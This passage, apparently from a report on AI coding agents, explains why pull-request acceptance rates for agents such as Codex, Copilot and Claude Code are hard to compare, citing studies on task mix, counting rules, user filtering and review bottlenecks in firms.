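In the same study, maintainers merged 77.9% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 68.0% of those from GitHub Copilot. This does not establish that Codex is the better agent, because the difference could come from the mix of tasks. At the rates in the table, an agent whose work was 80% documentation and 20% new features would have an acceptance rate of 79%, while an equally good agent with the opposite mix would have a rate of 69%, a gap almost as large as the one between Codex and Copilot.

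The mix of tasks probably isn't the whole explanation, because *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that Codex had the highest acceptance rate for most kinds of task and was the only one of five agents above 80% for both new features and bug fixes. But the agents also had different users and worked on different projects. Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews, and Codex's averaged 1.39. Copilot may have worked on harder tasks or in stricter projects, or its code may have needed more discussion.

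The rates also depend on which pull requests researchers include. "A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects" puts Copilot's overall acceptance rate at 45%, far below the 68.0% in the other study. A gap this large can arise when one study counts undecided pull requests and the other doesn't. If maintainers have merged 45 out of 100 pull requests, rejected 21 and not yet decided on 34, the acceptance rate is 45% with the undecided ones included and 68% without them.

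Users also filter an agent's work before maintainers see it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 30 are good. Its user deletes 60 of the bad ones and opens pull requests for the other 40. If the maintainers merge only the 30 good ones, the public record shows a 75% acceptance rate for an agent that succeeded 30% of the time. A user who caught more of the bad attempts could raise the acceptance rate further without any change to the agent.

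A merged pull request may also contain substantial human work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) studied 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged pull requests needed no further changes, so about 46% of the total were merged as submitted.

A rejection also does not always mean that the code was bad. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an examination of 717 closed pull requests from agents, in which 33% of the rejections had no visible reason. Some of these pull requests may have been duplicates, or the maintainers may have lost interest.

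Comparing agents with people working on the same projects removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged developers' Claude Code pull requests less often than those the same developers had written by hand for the same projects. This is better evidence that using the agent made a difference, but the developers may have given Claude different kinds of work from those they kept for themselves.

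### From faster coding to finished software

Records can support stronger conclusions about cause and effect when organisations start using a tool at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million records of coding, project tasks and meetings from 718 firms. They compared changes in firms that had just adopted AI with changes over the same period in firms that had not. This removes the effect of anything that happened to all the firms at once, such as a holiday. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without AI, which may be wrong if firms tend to adopt AI when they are about to expand.

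Chen and Stratton found that both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but that their firms' output of software rose by less. Code review was the obstacle with agents. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 25, using an agent to double the number it writes will raise the number it releases by only a quarter. The gain would be smaller if reviews also took longer because the code needed more correction.
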